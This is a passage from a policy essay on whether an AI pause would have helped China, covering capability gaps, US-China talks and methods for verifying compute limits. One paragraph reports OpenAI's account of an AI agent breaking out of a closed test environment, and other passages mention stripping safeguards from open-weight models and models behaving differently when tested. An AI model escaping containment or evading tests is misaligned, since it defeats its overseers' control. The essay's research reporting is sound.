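The most useful estimates measure the gap in time. Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI combined the results of many benchmarks into a single index and found that Chinese models since 2023 had taken an average of seven months to match the American frontier, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the generally accepted figure was about seven months.

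If Chinese laboratories had kept up their speed during a six-month American halt, the average American lead of seven months would have shrunk to one. The largest, 14 months, would have shrunk to eight, and the smallest, four months, would have become a two-month deficit. The Future of Life Institute's claim that six months was too short for others to catch up is therefore right for the average lead but wrong for the smallest. The true loss would probably have been smaller, because part of the Chinese laboratories' speed seems to come from copying, which slows as the gap narrows. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee, attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and cites federal findings that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest those models' outputs.

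Other measures are harder to turn into months. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. In *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, a Brookings Institution podcast, Chan puts Chinese models at 90 per cent of American capability for a lower price. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead", especially in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Most leading American models are closed, so China can lead in open-weight models even if its best models trail America's.

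The gap may also be narrower in the fields that worry governments most. The House committees say nobody can still assume that China is safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is close to six months, so the finding does not show that the American lead has collapsed. The difference in access is more alarming, because anyone can download Zhipu's model and, by the committees' estimate, strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars in compute.

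### What Beijing has said and what it has promised

China's president talks about the dangers of AI more readily than one would expect from Sankar's argument. Xi (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control" (*Full text*, the official English version of the speech). He called for early agreement on a global framework, with an important role for the United Nations. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which sounds like a complaint about American restrictions on technology.

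His four principles include neither a cap on AI nor a pause. His specific promises would spread the technology: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI centres with regional organisations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also celebrated the creation of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. All this is as compatible with a sincere fear of losing control of AI as with a wish to look responsible while selling more of it.

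Trump and Xi went a little further at the White House in late September, at their second summit of the year. In matching announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The next round of talks had not yet taken place by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel.

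These are commitments to talk and to set up a way to warn each other, and neither country gave up any AI development to make them. They still have some value. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their own hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban, although the Cuban missile crisis, which led to both agreements, had frightened them far more than anything in AI has so far.

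China may also want something different from the race. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told the House Select Committee in written testimony that the Chinese industry focuses more on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into the physical world, partly because it lacks compute and capital. If so, Beijing might find a cap on the largest training runs fairly easy to accept, since few Chinese companies could afford to reach it, and Washington might refuse it for the same reason.

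### Chinese models in American products

Sankar feared that politically constrained Chinese models would become the world's standard. The United States did not pause, and Chinese models spread anyway, even among American companies. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), published by the news site The Record, covers the House committees' report of 20 November. The committees' Republican chairmen cited Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses customised versions of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the committees' figure of roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day for one Airbnb assistant.

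Qwen is popular well beyond these companies. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face. A claim that 80 per cent of American AI start-ups use Chinese open models also circulates, but The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* attributes it only to "some estimates", so it deserves little weight.

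The committees found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model could compete on price and performance. A lead in frontier models does not by itself change this. Airbnb does not need the world's most capable model to answer questions about a booking, and it can run Qwen on servers in the United States without paying Alibaba.

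Chinese models spread even though there was no pause. A pause could still have done harm. If Chinese models had become the most capable as well as the cheapest, customers who now pay for American quality would have had less reason to do so. But a pause on the letter's terms would have still allowed American companies to publish cheap open models no more powerful than GPT-4. The committees' first group of recommendations is to build an open American alternative to the Chinese models.

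The spread of Chinese models is also stronger evidence about market share than about values. The chairmen argue that a company that adopts a model also takes in the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of its developers. But a customer-service assistant rarely has reason to discuss the overthrow of the Chinese state, and a company that has the model's weights can retrain it. The committees' more serious warning is that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, but that danger would exist whether or not American laboratories paused.

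### The American side in 2026

Some of the people building American AI now want restraint, provided that it is shared. In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

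The new letter asks governments to make a slowdown possible, whereas the 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop immediately. The new request more or less accepts Sankar's objection to stopping alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same thinking among the laboratories, none of which can risk slowing down alone.

OpenAI did stop by itself for a time. It says that an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment in September, and that it responded by halting work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) reports this in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, along with a proposal that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, made on 30 November. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards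 are adequate before passing each limit. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to laboratories that broke the rules. Those are the parts that failed in the Biological Weapons Convention, and a company that fears being undercut has reason to want them settled before it slows down.

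President Trump has moved less. Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September he rejected calls to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". By November he was more open to rules, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). His condition, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the Reuters story, *特朗普谈AI安全* (2026), was that regulation must not leave the United States a distant second to China.

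A unilateral pause might well fail that test. A mutual pause could pass it, since the country in the lead would keep its lead as long as both complied. But neither government has publicly offered the other a pause or tried one, so nobody has seen China refuse. Sankar's premise and the hope that China would agree both still rest on guesses about how Beijing would respond.

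## Whether a pause could be checked: technical studies of verification

If China agreed to a pause, the United States would still have to check that Chinese laboratories had stopped, and China would want to check the American ones. In April 2023, Matheny thought a verifiable pause was "close to impossible". He gave the senators no technical reason, but his prepared statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), contains a likely one: AI technologies "lack conventional intelligence signatures that distinguish benign from malicious use". From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

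### Why inspectors would count chips

Most proposals for checking a pause track compute, not the abilities of a rival's models. Counting chips is easier than judging what a secret model can do, so these proposals partly answer an objection in the Australian Institute of International Affairs commentary *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, which asks why any restraint would hold if nobody can verify frontier capability.

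*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), compares chips with the other things a developer needs as targets for monitoring. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that they are easy to hide. High-end AI chips have few other uses, and frontier training takes thousands of them for months.

Production of the chips also depends on very few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a handful of suppliers provide the specialised memory and the machines that print the circuits. He expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold.

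### From a threshold to a search

An agreement would start with a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. The threshold determines how many chips inspectors have to find. Researchers usually estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. To pass GPT-4's total within a six-month pause, a secret programme would need about 3,200 H100s running continuously.

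Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a much lower limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform that many operations. The low threshold for monitoring leaves a wide margin of safety, but it would bring many small sites under inspection.

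Each country would then declare its chips, and inspectors would count them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say this could begin immediately, with inspectors visiting data centres and security cameras showing whether chips leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also classes inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

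Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would put auditors in chip factories as well. They would make sure every new chip went to a registered data centre, or "whitesite", where other auditors would check that the monitoring equipment was in place and working. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the aim is for each country to be confident that it knows where at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips are.

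An inspector who knows where a chip is still needs to find out what it is doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, published in March 2023, a month before the hearing, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and rerun parts of the declared training to see whether they got the same result. Baker and colleagues build on this idea, but they warn that a developer might fake the records, and that it is unclear which extra tests would be enough to catch this.

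Rerunning a rival's training also requires a computer that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the inspectors supply and operate the machines while the inspected country controls everything that leaves the room. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all data that enters or leaves a cluster without relying on chips that both sides trust. The paper does not settle how to decide whether the declared work is allowed.

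Scher and Thiergart propose a simpler method. Inspectors could divide a data centre's chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. A group could still run an existing model and send out its answers, but it could not exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. The inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to see any code. The method suits a pause particularly well because, under the pause letter's proposal, existing systems would stay in use while larger training runs stopped.

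The last step, and probably the hardest, is the search for undeclared chips. Satellite images, suppliers' records and informants can help. Baker and colleagues note that a system of checks is only as good as its weakest part, because a country that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation in a declared data centre but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a country that wanted to cheat would face a 30 per cent chance of being caught, just short of the 32 per cent needed to deter cheating in Gan's example.

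### What exists and what is still a design

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so several together would provide backup.

| Layer | What it would check | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip ran | Early versions on sale, probably not secure against a state |
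| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data exchanged match the declared work | Design; the analysis is an unsolved problem |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done | Design; several unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any false or missing declaration | Usable now, reliability unclear |
| Interviews with staff | The same | Usable now, reliability unclear |
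| National intelligence | The same, even without the other side's consent | In use for other treaties, reliability unclear |

It will probably be possible to evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Security features in chips have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and a competitor's technologies of this kind. If the features in existing AI chips prove inadequate, the chips may need replacing. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion. Some versions of taps and sensors avoid this problem because engineers could add them to chips already in use.

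The three layers that rely on people need little preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informants. But the Soviet Union hid the scale of its far larger biological weapons programme until a defector described it. AI may also reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that most methods need years of research. One of the more promising methods, a secure processor attached to each AI chip to check its work, could take less than two years to design and test. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary, gives a timeline of one to two years for Plan A's verification technology. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of an interview about Plan A, put the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars.

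These are forecasts for work that had barely begun. In early 2025 Baker and colleagues found little or no research on most of the problems they list. They mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of devices, and another $2–10 million announced in 2025 for hardware methods more broadly. In the closest thing to a real trial, a British government pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, used security features in chips to test AI models confidentially. Everyone involved was cooperating, so the pilot provides little evidence about how verification would work with a hostile state. IFP, an American think tank, has since recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

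A six-month pause that began in April 2023 would have ended before any of the new devices were ready. Governments would have had to rely on inspectors, cameras, informants and spies. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless think that verifying many agreements is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", provided that governments have the will and allow enough access. Intrusive inspections can make up for missing technology. Barnett notes that, at the extreme, countries could switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would be easy to check at declared sites, but it would shut down the services that the pause letter meant to leave running. The main difficulties are therefore stopping training while everything else continues and finding undeclared chips.

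### Matheny's own proposals

Matheny asked the same subcommittee for several of the tools that a verified pause would use. He wanted companies to report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁷ bit operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). If each calculation uses 16-bit numbers, 10²⁷ bit operations is about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, or three times the estimate for GPT-4. His threshold for reporting training runs was therefore not far above the threshold at which the pause letter would have stopped them.

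President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced a similar reporting rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A country that requires such reports already has much of the information it would need to declare under an agreement.

Matheny also wanted strict export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, with licences for harmless uses of chips "that can be remotely throttled". He proposed research on built-in chip controls that would prevent anyone from training large models without security safeguards. He called these controls a possible "moon shot", so he did not think they were close. They would belong to the first of the six layers.

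His position is still consistent, because his proposals would let Washington see and restrict what others did with chips, whereas a mutual pause would also let Beijing see what American laboratories did. The United States is unlikely to welcome Chinese influence over the pace of its AI development. But the overlap suggests that his "close to impossible" was a judgement about politics at least as much as about technology.

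RAND has published more hopeful work since then, although its papers represent their authors' views and not necessarily Matheny's. Baker and colleagues conclude that states "could eventually verify compliance" with rules on large-scale AI, so Matheny may still have been right about 2023. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends that the United States make itself resilient to whatever course AI takes, and does not aim to restrict the pace.

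### Hidden sites and smuggled chips

The 1.5 per cent left out of Plan A's 98.5 per cent could be enough for one secret training run. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. If 1.5 per cent of them went missing, that would be about 60,000 chips, and Barnett says a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 to train.

Plan A's defenders reply that a secret project would have far less compute than an open one, so it would progress slowly. In one version of their scenario, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s when about 200 million exist. They also doubt that anyone could replace a data centre with scattered ordinary computers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale,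 and Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. This is a good reply to the fear that a cheat will overtake everyone else, but it is weaker if a single model just above the threshold would be dangerous, because a slow project might still build one.

Smuggling, which Barnett calls a particular concern, makes the initial count of chips less certain. Smuggled chips may leave no sales records for inspectors to follow, and countries expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Auditors in factories could track new chips but could not find those already hidden.

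Scher and Thiergart point out that American export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that an agreement needs. But the controls also give China a reason to conceal any chips it has obtained illegally. China could hardly declare all its chips without admitting to these, so an agreement would probably need some form of amnesty. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how buyers used exported chips, the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries.

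### Inspections that expose secrets

Much of the research aims to address Coe and Vaynman's worry that inspections can reveal too much, by finding ways to answer narrow questions without revealing anything else. An automated test could examine a model inside a sealed computer and report only whether the model passed. Inspectors could travel with an escort, as they have under nuclear agreements. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the risk that this would help an attacker.

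These precautions are most convincing for commercial data centres. Barnett thinks states may refuse to admit inspectors to military sites that contain AI chips, and even an honest government would then struggle to prove that it was hiding nothing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds workable ways to verify some agreements even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. However, it predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. An agreement could exclude those devices and cover only large training runs, but it would still have to account for any military data centre big enough to carry one out.

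### Better algorithms

A compute threshold also weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of three to 60 every year.

Barnett's range implies that the 3,200 H100s needed to match GPT-4 during a pause would fall over six months to about 1,850 at the slowest rate or 410 at the fastest, a reduction by a factor of between 1.7 and 7.7. Inspectors could allow for that by setting a low threshold from the start. Over five years, even the slowest rate would reduce the requirement 243-fold, to about 13 chips, and the fastest would make a compute limit meaningless well before then.

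Barnett concludes that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might check such restrictions. Their task is easier because testing new ideas takes compute, and because few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret. But interviews with researchers will reveal less if AI systems do more of the research, and both countries would have to accept restrictions on what their scientists may study.

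Another weakness of a short pause is how quickly a country outside it could catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. He therefore recommends letting members of an agreement withdraw at four months' notice, so that they could respond before an outsider overtook them. In a six-month pause, a member that gave notice in the first two months could resume training before the pause was due to end.
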